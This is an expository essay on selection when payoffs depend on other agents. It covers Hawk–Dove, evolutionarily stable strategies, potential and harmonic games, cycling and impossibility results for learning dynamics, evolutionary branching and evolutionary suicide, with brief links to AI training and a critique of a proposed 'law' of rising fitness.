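# Selection when the environment is made of other agents: changing payoffs, equilibria and lock-in

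## Fixed and changing environments under selection

Selection is the process by which some variants in a population become more common than others because they survive, reproduce or attract imitators at a higher rate. Charles Darwin described it in living things, and others have since applied the idea to customs, firms and computer programs. In the usual model, the environment gives each variant a fixed score, and the population moves towards the best score within reach. This model works well for some traits, but badly when a variant's score depends mainly on what other members of the population are doing, because the score changes as they adapt too. Evolutionary game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with this situation.

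An agent is whatever carries the variant (an animal, a firm, a program), and a strategy is the variant itself, usually a rule of behaviour. The payoff is the score that determines whether a strategy spreads. When the payoff is reproductive success, biologists call it fitness.

### What counts as selection

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in that success. Lewontin pointed out that a population would still evolve if the resemblance came from culture instead of genes. Selection also doesn't require scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster.

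*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) uses a series of problem cases to show that the recipe for natural selection needs some repair. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, height is inherited, and height stops mattering in the next generation. The population still becomes taller, so parents must pass on the trait but need not pass on their reproductive success. Or suppose every individual splits into two, type A daily and type B every second day. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, but A still takes over, so success has to be measured as a rate. Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation to be random. Selection can act on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, though it then explains less of the result.

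With those corrections, the definition covers many processes, but it fits some much better than others. Breeding fits almost exactly, because the breeder decides which organisms reproduce, as predators or weather do in the wild. Imitation fits less well. According to a teaching page from the College of the Holy Cross, the simplest models assume asexual reproduction or, for learned behaviour, plain copying, so the same equations apply to both. But people choose whom to copy and often improve what they copy.

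Markets fit the definition of selection even more loosely. If firms follow different pricing rules and the loss-makers close, the surviving rules make up a larger share of the market, but nothing has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar case, in which disease kills one type in a population faster than another while none of them breed. He treats such culling as part of selection, but not enough alone. In markets, the role of reproduction is filled when profitable firms expand or newcomers copy them.

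Gradient training, the method behind most current AI systems, is the worst fit of the four processes. A program contains a large set of adjustable numbers. The training procedure works out which small change to each number would raise a score, makes those changes, and repeats. Each version resembles the one before it, and the score determines how the program changes, but the process doesn't require a population of rivals, and the variation is directed throughout. Developers do something closer to breeding when they train many versions and keep the best. Gradient training has fairly little in common with the other processes, but in all of them a score determines which behaviour persists, so it matters whether other agents can change the score.

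### Landscapes that stay put and landscapes that move

A payoff landscape maps each possible strategy to its payoff, given what everyone else is doing. In a cold climate, thin fur loses heat, while very thick fur is heavy and takes more food to grow, so the payoff is highest at some thickness in between. If all the neighbours grew thicker fur, the best thickness would stay the same. A cooling climate would shift it, and the animals would then have to adapt, but the climate does not respond to their fur.

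Maynard Smith (1982), in the introduction to *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, illustrated the contrast with a soaring bird. The shape of its wing is a problem for optimisation theory, which requires knowing the air it flies in, how lift and drag vary with wing shape, and what feathers allow, but not what other birds do. Its dispersal, or how far it moves from its birthplace, calls for game theory, because birds move to find mates, avoid competition and share protection against predators, all of which depend on where other birds go.

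Tree height is a clear example of a changing fitness landscape. A tree gains light by growing taller than its neighbours, so the best height for it depends on theirs. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) describes how the trees grow taller and taller, putting far more resources into their trunks while getting the same sunlight on average as before.

Biologists often divide an environment into its physical and living parts, a division that Kitchell and Hoffman treat as basic to the study of natural selection. This is similar to the distinction between fixed and changing environments, but not the same. A food plant that never evolves is alive, yet it can be as fixed as the weather for the animal that eats it, as long as grazing does not thin it out.

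### Hawk and Dove

In the standard small example, two animals meet over a prize worth 2. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by 4. A Dove displays, but retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each wins half the time and is injured half the time, for an average payoff of (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A negative payoff means fewer offspring than the animal would have had without the contest. Two Doves share the prize, or win it equally often.

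| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the share of Hawks in the population, and let animals meet at random. A Hawk's average payoff is then −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p, and a Dove's is 1 − p. A Hawk does about twice as well as a Dove when Hawks are rare, but worse than a Dove when nearly every animal is a Hawk. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's payoff depends on how common it and its rivals are. Lewontin thought that such selection "may even be the rule" in nature.

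Selection stops when the two payoffs are equal, 2 − 3p = 1 − p, which happens at p = 1/2. Every animal then earns 1/2, whereas every animal would earn 1 if all were Doves. The average payoff is 1 − 2p², which falls as Hawks increase, so in a population that starts out almost entirely Dove, selection lowers the average at every step. On a fixed landscape, a spreading strategy raises the average. Here the average falls because each Hawk gains at the expense of the animals it meets.

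The replicator equation describes how fast this happens. Its rule is that a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average:

dp/dt = p × [(2 − 3p) − (1 − 2p²)] = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The right-hand side is positive when p lies between 0 and 1/2 and negative when it lies between 1/2 and 1, so any mixed population heads for one half. It is also zero at p = 0 and p = 1, for a duller reason. The equation has no mutation in it, and a strategy with no carriers has nobody to multiply. A single mutant Hawk among Doves is enough to set things going. (A fixed hill does lurk in this particular game. The quantity p(1 − p) rises all the way to its peak at one half, which makes Hawk–Dove a simple case of what theorists call a potential game, but the height of that hill is nobody's payoff.)

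A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by switching alone. All-Dove is not an equilibrium, because a lone Hawk would earn 2 instead of 1. All-Hawk is not one either, because a lone Dove would earn 0 instead of −1. If everyone plays Hawk at random half the time, Hawk and Dove both earn 1/2 on average, so nobody gains by switching and this is an equilibrium.

The condition that nobody gains by switching strategies doesn't settle what happens when a newcomer does equally well. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) addressed this in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* with the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Their formal definition has two conditions. A strategy I must do at least as well against I as any alternative J does. If some J ties, I must do better against J than J does against itself.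 Without the second condition, J could become more common by chance until J's were regularly meeting each other.

We need the tie-break for the half-and-half strategy because every alternative earns 1/2 against it. If an alternative plays Hawk with probability q, the half-and-half strategy earns 3/2 − 2q against it, while the alternative earns 1 − 2q² against itself. The difference is 2(q − 1/2)², which is positive for every q other than one half, so half-and-half is an ESS. The population could consist of pure Hawks and pure Doves in equal numbers, or of animals that each vary their behaviour from one contest to the next. The average payoffs are the same either way.

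Everyone would do better if all agents played Dove, but all-Dove is not an equilibrium. If a population agreed to play Dove, Hawks would start to spread again as soon as one appeared. The low payoff at one half is therefore not an example of lock-in, in which a population stays at an equilibrium because leaving it would require many agents to change at once.

### Where the ideas came from

Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, introduced the landscape picture at a congress in 1932. Dietrich and Skipper describe it as a surface like a topographical map, with contours that mark differences in fitness among gene combinations. In the drawing, the population moves across a surface that stays fixed. Wright worried that selection carries a species to the nearest peak and leaves it there, even if other peaks are higher. According to *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008), he drew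 the landscape because his mentor feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. Pigliucci thinks the metaphor is deeply flawed. Wright's own figures implied about 9,000 dimensions, and no measure of distance makes it possible to arrange gene combinations on a flat page.

Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, recounts that John Nash's 1949 thesis interpreted equilibrium in games as the average behaviour of whole populations whose members need not reason much, but that part went unpublished for decades. R. A. Fisher in 1930 and W. D. Hamilton in 1967 used frequency-dependent arguments to explain the ratio of sons to daughters. In 1970 George Price sent *Nature* a manuscript on why animals that retaliate do well in fights. Maynard Smith, who reviewed it, liked the idea but found the paper far too long. He worked out a formal definition, discovered that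 Price had never published, and proposed a joint paper. They showed that wrestling without using its fangs could benefit the individual snake, contrary to the belief that snakes show this restraint for the good of the species.

In "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973), the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed, from fossil evidence, that a species' chance of extinction does not fall as it gets older. He explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in place: each species keeps adapting, but its rivals do too, so none gets lastingly ahead. The fossil pattern has not held up everywhere. Nautilus (2025), in *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do With a Species Extinction*, reported an analysis of 20,000 fossils by University of Zurich researchers in which younger species of sharks and rays died out more readily than older ones.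 In a three-species game, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, found that all the species kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. Rivals are still part of a species' environment, but these results make it unsafe to assume that they will keep adapting to each other forever.

### Fixed rules and fixed payoffs

The rules of a game, meaning the list of strategies and the payoffs for each pairing, can stay fixed while the payoffs facing one agent change. In Hawk–Dove, the payoff table never changes, but a Hawk's expected payoff ranges from 2 when all its opponents are Doves to −1 when they are all Hawks.

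The same thing happens in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, which has five strategies and no Dove. Hawk averages 80.0 against Mouse, a strategy that never uses dangerous tactics and flees from them, and −19.5 against another Hawk. The best performer is Retaliator, which fights conventionally unless its opponent escalates. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator an ESS, though it does not quite meet their formal definition one page later. Mouse earns 29.0 against Retaliator, the same as Retaliator earns against itself, and the tie-break is also tied, so Mice can drift in. Once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliator, a strategy that occasionally tests its opponent with an attack, replaces Retaliator as the most common type, even though every entry in the payoff table stays constant.

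A change in the rules differs from a change in the other agents' strategies. When Maynard Smith and Price considered raising the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move from 0.10 to 0.90, they concluded that Hawk would become an ESS, because striking first would now usually settle the fight. An animal whose old strategy began to fail could not tell from its own losses whether the weapons had changed or only its neighbours. The difference matters greatly for prediction, because one can, at least in principle, work out in advance where the population may come to rest under fixed rules, but has to work it out again from a new payoff table if the rules change.

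One case in which an agent can treat the others as fixed is when the population is at rest. In a Hawk–Dove population at p = 1/2, a newcomer faces constant payoffs. Every strategy earns 1/2, so the newcomer can't tell from these payoffs what holds the population in place. Those forces appear only when enough agents change strategy together to shift p. Treating the others as fixed is therefore safe for one agent in a large population, but unsafe when evaluating a strategy that many agents are about to adopt.

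In the other case, the others adapt much more slowly than the agent does. Suppose 10 per cent of the population are Hawks, so that a Hawk earns 1.7. An animal that learns within a small fraction of the equation's unit of time can treat the population as a fixed environment and take 1.7 as given. The same population is a changing environment for an animal that commits to being a Hawk for five units, because the Hawk share rises to about 45 per cent in that time and the animal's payoff falls to about 0.66.

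If the others adapt much faster than the agent, they are not fixed, but they may always have finished responding to its current strategy. Each of its strategies then has a stable payoff that includes the others' response, provided that they do settle, and always on the same response. The case is harder when all the agents adapt at similar speeds and none has settled. It is harder still if one agent is big enough to provoke the changes it then has to adapt to, which is called endogenous non-stationarity in writing about AI systems. The payoffs at one moment are then a poor guide to the payoffs at the next, and one has to follow all the agents at once.

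## Theory: games with a fixed set of strategies

Following every agent at once is hard, but in some games one fixed function of the whole population's state rises for as long as selection continues. We can then reason about selection as we would in a fixed environment. Other games have no such function, and in some of them the population never settles. The rules stay fixed in all the games below.

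### Shared payoffs

The easiest case is a game in which both players in a meeting receive the same payoff. Suppose people in a town use payment app A or B, and can pay each other only through the same app. When two A users meet, each gets 2; when two B users meet, each gets 1; and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If a share x of the town uses A, the average payoff is 2x for an A user, 1 − x for a B user, and 2x² + (1 − x)² for the whole town.

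Under the replicator equation, people move towards the app that pays more, which raises the average at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs (the mean squared distance of payoffs from their average). On a fixed landscape that would be the whole effect. Here the payoffs also change as people switch, and because every meeting pays both sides equally, this adds exactly as much again. In symbols, let xᵢ be the share of strategy i and fᵢ its payoff. If the payoff to i against j always equals the payoff to j against i, then

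d(average)/dt = 2 Σ fᵢ (dxᵢ/dt) = 2 Σ xᵢ fᵢ (fᵢ − average) = 2 × variance

A variance is never negative, so the average can't fall, but it can stop far below its highest possible value. If 20 per cent of the town uses A, an A user earns 0.4 and a B user 0.8, so A dies out. The average rises from 0.72 to 1, although everyone would earn 2 if the whole town used A. The dividing line is at x = 1/3, where the average is lowest. Wright's worry about populations stuck on low peaks therefore applies here unchanged.

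### Potential games

A fixed hill can exist even when agents don't share the same payoffs. In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a potential game as one with a single function φ of everyone's choices, such that whenever one agent switches alone, φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) describes two consequences when there are finitely many combinations of choices. First, φ has a highest point, where no agent can gain by switching alone, so that point is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent needs to randomise. Second, agents who take turns improving their own payoffs must eventually stop, because each switch raises φ and φ can take only finitely many values.

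Traffic is the usual example. For each road, add up the delay a driver would face with one car on it, then with two, and so on up to the current number. A driver who changes roads removes the last term from the old road's sum and adds a term to the new road's sum, so the total over all roads changes by exactly as much as that driver's own delay. The potential is this total with its sign reversed.

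William Sandholm, an economist, extended the idea to large populations. The test there is whether strategies affect each other equally: one more user of j must change the payoff to i by as much as one more user of i changes the payoff to j. (The test can ignore anything that raises or lowers all payoffs together, because selection ignores it too.) If the test holds, there is a function V whose slope in the direction of each strategy is that strategy's payoff, and the replicator equation gives

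dV/dt = Σ fᵢ (dxᵢ/dt) = variance

When payoffs are shared, V is half the average payoff, which is why the average rose at twice the variance. In a single population with only two strategies, V always exists, because the population can only move along a line and one can add up the payoff difference along it. In Hawk–Dove this sum is p(1 − p).

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They never meet again, so neither can return a favour or punish a betrayal.

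| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff to a defector | 5 | 1 |

Let p now be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 3p and a defector earns 1 + 4p, so defectors always earn 1 + p more. The average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which falls as p falls. Once a single defector appears in a population of cooperators, selection therefore lowers the average payoff from 3 to 1. Going from 99 per cent cooperators to 1 per cent takes about six and a half units of time in the replicator equation.

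The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, meaning that when one agent switches strategy, a single function φ changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. Here φ is 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. The first agent to defect gains 2, and the other then gains 1 by defecting too. The population therefore moves uphill on a fixed landscape, and anyone who knows the payoff table can predict that it will end at mutual defection. But φ measures only the gains from switching, and the two agents' combined payoff falls from 6 to 5 to 2 as φ rises.

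A method from Candogan and colleagues shows where the loss comes from. It separates out the "nonstrategic" part of each payoff, which depends only on what the others do. Averaged over its own two choices, an agent gets 4 from meeting a cooperator and 0.5 from meeting a defector. Subtracting those amounts leaves a cooperator with −1 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector, and a defector with +1 and +0.5 respectively. In this reduced game, selection raises the average payoff from −1 to 0.5. The subtracted part falls from 4 to 0.5, and no agent's choice responds to it, because no agent can change its own share.

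The nonstrategic part doesn't affect which outcomes are equilibria, but it greatly affects how good they are. Candogan and colleagues prove that if a game has equilibria in which nobody randomises, changing only this part can make those equilibria coincide with the Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody could gain without someone else losing. The change leaves the agents' incentives the same. So one can't infer that a population is doing well from the fact that it has settled, or from the strategy it has settled on.

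### A claimed law of rising fitness

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) proposes seven laws for systems that pursue goals and decide how many copies of themselves to run, with AI agents as the main case. The first law makes two claims: mean fitness is a Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that never falls as the process runs, and dominated types go extinct. The prisoner's dilemma fits only the second claim. Cooperation is dominated because it earns less than defection against every opponent, so it dies out, but its extinction lowers mean fitness.

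The theorem behind the law has an assumption that the short statement leaves out. Vallier writes the change in average fitness as a sum:

d(average)/dt = variance + E

Here E is the effect of changing shares on the payoffs themselves. Vallier assumes that E is never larger in size than γ times the variance, for some γ below 1. If so, the variance always wins and the average rises. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a short calculation gives

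E = −(4 − p)/(1 + p) × variance

The ratio is 1.5 when nearly everyone cooperates and rises to 4 when nearly everyone defects, so the assumption fails at every mix of the two types. With equal numbers of each, the variance is 0.5625 and E is −1.3125, so the average falls at a rate of 0.75.

In a simpler dilemma, a cooperator gives up c of its own payoff so that its partner gains b, and a defector does nothing. Then E is −b/c times the variance. The assumption holds only if b is less than c, which means that cooperators lose more than their partners gain and the population is better off without them. Vallier's law therefore requires agents to affect each other less than they affect themselves. That could be reasonable for programs that differ mainly in how much computing they use for the same task, but it excludes social dilemmas.

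Vallier states the assumption and has formalised the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, with some standard results taken as axioms. I see no reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but checking the proof doesn't establish whether a given population meets the assumption. The assumption as written is also stricter than necessary, because the proof only needs E not to be too negative. In a game like the one with two payment apps, which Vallier uses as an example of the law, E equals the variance, so no γ below 1 satisfies the assumption, even though the average rises twice as fast as it would on a fixed landscape.

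### Rock–paper–scissors

A population with two strategies can only move along a line, so under the replicator equation it cannot go round in circles. With three strategies it can. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors, let a win be worth w, let a loss cost l, and let a tie be worth nothing. The payoffs are then:

- rock: ws − lp
- paper: wr − ls
- scissors: wp − lr

The average is (w − l)(rp + ps + sr). To see where the population goes, we can follow the product of the three shares, which is largest (1/27) when they are equal and zero when any strategy is missing. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the shares:

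d ln(rps)/dt = (w − l) × [1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)]

The bracket is zero when the shares are equal and positive everywhere else, so the outcome depends on the sign of w − l.

If a win adds as much to a player's payoff as a loss subtracts, the game is zero-sum and the product of the three shares stays constant. The population then follows a closed loop around the equal mix. If it starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, paper grows first because there is so much rock to beat, then scissors grows because there is so much paper, and then rock recovers. Each share keeps swinging between about 19 and 50 per cent indefinitely.

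The average payoff is zero throughout. Vallier concedes that the law fails here, but wrongly attributes the failure to a lack of variance to drive selection. At the starting point just described, with stakes of 1, paper earns 0.25 and scissors −0.25, and that difference moves the population. The average stays at zero because E exactly cancels the variance.

If a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, the product of the three frequencies rises and the population spirals in to the equal mix, which is an ESS. If a loss subtracts more, the product falls and the population spirals outwards, spending longer and longer periods as almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors. In the equation, no strategy's frequency ever reaches zero, but a real population contains a whole number of individuals, so a strategy that keeps becoming rare will eventually disappear by chance.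 If scissors disappears first, paper then eliminates rock and the cycle ends.

The closed loop occurs only when w and l match exactly. It is best seen as the boundary between the two spirals, so I wouldn't expect a living population to stay on it for long. Field biologists have found this kind of cycle in lizards, and experimenters have built it with bacteria.

We can also write the game as the sum of two simpler ones. The first is zero-sum rock–paper–scissors with a stake of (w + l)/2. In the second, both players receive (w − l)/2 whenever they choose different moves. The winner's total is then w and the loser's is −l. The zero-sum game makes the population cycle. The second game gives both players the same payoff, so it has a fixed fitness landscape. If w is greater than l, this game rewards variety, and the equal mix is the highest point of the landscape. If w is less than l, it penalizes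 variety, and the equal mix is the lowest point.

### Potential and cyclic parts

Candogan and colleagues showed that every finite game splits up in this way. They draw a point for each combination of choices and an arrow for each switch by a single agent, labelled with what that agent gains. In a potential game the labels are differences in height, so they add up to zero around any loop. Going round the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, gives 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whoever has just lost gains 2 by turning their coin over, so the four gains around the loop add up to 8 and cannot be differences in height.

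A standard theorem about flows on graphs then separates any set of labels into a part that comes from heights and a part that only circulates. Candogan and colleagues call a game with no height part harmonic. At every point of such a game, the incentives to leave and the incentives to arrive cancel out. It is always an equilibrium for every player to choose at random with equal probabilities, and apart from exceptional cases there is no equilibrium without randomising. With the nonstrategic part from the prisoner's dilemma included, a game splits uniquely into three parts.

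Counting dimensions gives some idea of how common each kind of structure is. For two players with two strategies each, it takes three numbers to specify the potential part and one to specify the harmonic part. For ten players with two strategies each, the potential part takes 1,023 numbers and the harmonic part takes 4,097, according to the formulas of Candogan and colleagues. A potential game with many agents is therefore a special case. Congestion and common interest produce such games, but one shouldn't assume that a game has a potential without a reason of that kind.

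The potential and harmonic parts of a game can interact, so the split does not reliably predict whether a population will settle or keep moving. Suppose that paper's win over rock is worth 6 and the other two wins are worth 3, and that each loser loses what the winner gains. By the formulas of Candogan and colleagues, the harmonic part of this game is ordinary rock–paper–scissors with a stake of 4, and the potential part is a bonus of 1 for choosing paper and a penalty of 1 for choosing rock. The game is still zero-sum, and under the replicator equation the population still circles for ever. The potential part only moves the centre of the circle, to a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors.

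In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) made a related split for gradient learners, programs that repeatedly adjust their numbers in the direction that lowers their own loss (a score they try to minimize). They divide the table of how the slope of each learner's loss responds to each number in the system, including other learners' numbers, into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero, the game is a potential game and all the learners are in effect descending one surface. If the symmetric part is zero, they call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations for a frictionless mechanical system, and the learners conserve something like energy.

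In the smallest example, one learner controls x and tries to lower xy, while another controls y and tries to lower −xy. With infinitely small steps, x² + y² never changes, so the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0, 0). If the learners instead take finite steps at the same time, each adjusting by η times the slope of its own loss, every step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium doubles in about 140 steps, even though each learner is reducing its own loss as fast as it can, given the other's current value. Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that without a single objective, there is no obvious way to measure progress.

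In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) used the split by Candogan and colleagues to define a measure called potentialness. It is the size of a game's potential part divided by the combined sizes of its potential and harmonic parts, which gives 1 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0 for matching pennies. They generated a million random games of each size studied and ran a standard learning algorithm on samples that had at least one strict equilibrium, where any agent that switched alone would do worse. The algorithm rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and mostly converged when it was above 0.6. Average potentialness fell as they added agents or actions, as the dimension count would suggest.

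Random tables are a poor model of real interactions, which have more structure, so Bichler and colleagues also tested some auctions. Learning converged in first-price and second-price auctions, but not in the all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids and potentialness is very low. In these games, learning began to converge at the point where a strict equilibrium appeared, so the measure may work partly by detecting whether such an equilibrium exists. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) uses a similar "potential share" based on squared sizes, so a potentialness of 0.6 corresponds to a share of about 0.69.

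### Limits on convergence

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) extends the earlier results on cycles, which covered one population or small examples, to a general class of learners in zero-sum games. Each learner favours the options that have done best so far, with a penalty that stops it from switching entirely to one of them. The replicator equation is a special case of this learning rule. If the game has an equilibrium in which every option has positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This holds even if the learners use different penalties, and in networks of pairwise zero-sum games.

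The proof works in continuous time and rests on two facts. The process preserves volume in a suitable space, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point. It also conserves a quantity, like the product of the shares in rock–paper–scissors, which keeps the cloud from drifting to the edge. Options that are not part of any equilibrium die out, and the learners keep moving among the rest.

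These learners' regret, the gap between what they earned on average and what the best single option would have earned, shrinks to zero. The time average of their play also converges to an equilibrium. But their play at any given time remains as far from equilibrium as ever, so someone who saw only the long-run averages would wrongly conclude that the system had settled.

*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) proves that the replicator equation is recurrent in all harmonic games, a class that partly overlaps with zero-sum games. It also reports that learning does worse in discrete steps than in continuous time. In two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every option, the usual step-by-step version of the algorithm moves away from equilibrium. An "optimistic" variant converges if its payoff information is perfect, but diverges otherwise.

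The inward spiral in rock–paper–scissors is consistent with this because it arises when a single population plays against itself, which is a different system from two separate learners with the same payoff table. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation, only strict equilibria attract nearby play. An equilibrium that requires randomising is never strict, so two such learners will not converge to the equal mix even when a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts.

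Two learners can also behave in more complicated ways than one population. One population's shares of rock, paper and scissors have two free numbers, and paths in two dimensions can't cross, so the shares can do little except settle or cycle. Two learners, each with its own mix, have four free numbers between them. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found that two simple learners playing rock–paper–scissors under fixed rules can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible.

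In 2003 the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in all games. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. The theorem covers deterministic adjustment in continuous time, based on the present state alone. Ordinary selection is uncoupled, since an animal's offspring depend on its own success, and so do a firm's profits. The correction proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues does find stable resting points in Hamiltonian games, but computing it requires knowing how the other learners' losses respond.

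Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped that restriction and still obtained an impossibility theorem. Their rules may use every player's payoffs and need only be deterministic, continuous and without memory, so that the present state fixes the next one. The proof uses a game in which two players have three strategies each and the equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of possible play. If every path led to the loop and play could keep recurring only there, the space would need to have a hole, as the loop does, but it has none. So under any such rule, some starting points lead to cycling, to rest at something other than an equilibrium, or to play that leaves an equilibrium after reaching it.

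Unlike that game, most games have a finite number of separate equilibria. For these, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works by computing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight toward it. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this computation in general, and selection cannot do it at all. The impossibility also holds for approximate equilibria, where no agent could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies, for tolerances up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. In this form, it applies to a whole range of games around the original one.

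Randomness can get around this problem. Milionis and colleagues note that Hart and Mas-Colell themselves later found an uncoupled rule with random moves that almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium.

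## Theory: new traits and shared resources

The games in the last section have a fixed list of strategies, and their payoffs depend only on who is playing what. But a bird's beak can have any depth, so mutation keeps adding strategies to the list. And a fishing boat's catch depends on how many fish are left as well as what the other boats do today. Theorists have modelled both situations, and in several of the models selection favours the better variant at every step but the population still ends up split, worse off or extinct.

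### Rare mutants

Adaptive dynamics is a theory, developed mainly in the 1990s, of how continuously variable traits evolve. Suppose that all the birds on an island have beaks of depth x, and that their numbers have levelled off because the food supports no more. Then a mutant with depth y appears. Let f(x, y) be the rate at which the mutant's descendants multiply while they are still rare. A mutant with y = x is just another resident, so f(x, x) = 0, and the slope of f at that point shows which way evolution will go. If the slope is positive, slightly deeper beaks spread and replace the residents, and the process starts again from the new x:

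dx/dt = M × (slope of f(x, y) as y changes, at y = x)

M measures the supply of mutations and affects only the speed.

Evolution under this equation stops where the slope is zero. *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points* (Doebeli and Ispolatov, 2010) gives two separate tests for such a point. Let A be the curvature of f in the mutant's trait, and let B be the rate at which the slope changes as the residents' trait changes. If A is negative, no nearby mutant can invade a population at the point. If A + B is negative, a population that starts nearby moves towards the point.

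On a fixed landscape, f is the difference between two heights, so B is zero and the tests agree. When a mutant's success depends on the residents, the tests can disagree in two ways. There may be a point where no nearby mutant can invade, yet a population that starts slightly to one side evolves away from it. Or a population may evolve toward a point where any nearby mutant can invade.

### How competition splits a population

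The standard model of competition shows how the second case arises. Measure beak depth from the value that suits the most plentiful seeds, so that this value is zero. The food supports K(x) birds of depth x, where K is a bell curve of width σK. Birds with identical beaks compete at full strength, and competition weakens with the difference between their beaks along another bell curve, α, of width σα. A rare mutant then grows at the rate

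f(x, y) = 1 − α(y, x) K(x)/K(y)

A very small change of beak hardly reduces competition, because α is flat at its peak. The slope of f is therefore K′(x)/K(x), and the population evolves toward the peak of K as it would if K were a fixed landscape. At the peak of K, the curvature A is 1/σα² − 1/σK². If competition is narrower than the food supply (σα < σK), A is positive and the residents are at the lowest point of the mutants' growth curve.

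Suppose σK = 2, σα = 1 and the residents are at zero. The food supports 12 per cent fewer birds with beaks one unit deeper, but those birds face 39 per cent less competition from the residents, so they multiply at a rate of 0.31. If σα were 3, they would face only 5 per cent less competition and would die out.

Mutants with shallower beaks do equally well, so the population splits into two groups that coexist and move apart. According to Doebeli and Ispolatov's formulas, the groups stop at about 0.99 on either side of zero, where each is again at a low point and can split again. Biologists call this evolutionary branching, and some use it as a model of how new species form. An observer who treated the environment as fixed would have correctly predicted where the population was going, but would have expected it to stay there without splitting.

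When Doebeli and Ispolatov replaced the bell curves with flatter-topped ones, using a fourth power instead of the square, they found that a population can branch even at an ESS if σα is between 1 and about 1.41 times σK. Rare mutants still can't invade, but two groups on opposite sides of the ESS can coexist and diverge once chance has made them common enough.

The equation for dx/dt assumes that mutations are small and so rare that the population settles before the next one arrives. It also ignores chance. In the simulations in *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games*, the theory predicted the path of large populations well but largely failed below a threshold size, because some populations died out and others never branched.

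### Evolutionary suicide

The population in the competition model always survives, but in other models each successful mutant makes the population less viable until it dies out. The review *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) treats this process as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinction, in which the environment changes and a species fails to adapt.

*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil* models soil microbes that release enzymes to break down dead matter into food, which any microbe nearby can absorb. The resident microbes spend a fraction φ of their resources on enzymes and the rest on growth. A rare mutant that spends φ′ multiplies at the rate (1 − φ′)g − d, where g depends on how much food the residents have released and d is the death rate. The slope of this rate with respect to φ′ is −g, which is always negative.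 A mutant that makes slightly less enzyme therefore eats the same food and grows faster, so it takes over, and the next mutant makes even less. Eventually the microbes release too little food to replace their dead.

In the prisoner's dilemma of the last section, selection lowered the average payoff from 3 to 1, where it stayed. The replicator equation tracks only each strategy's share of the population, so it can't show the population dying out. In models that include population size but allow only full cooperators and full defectors, the two types can coexist indefinitely. Parvinen (2010), in *Adaptive dynamics of cooperation may prevent the coexistence of defectors and cooperators*, found that the results change dramatically when the level of cooperation can evolve continuously, and that the population may die out.

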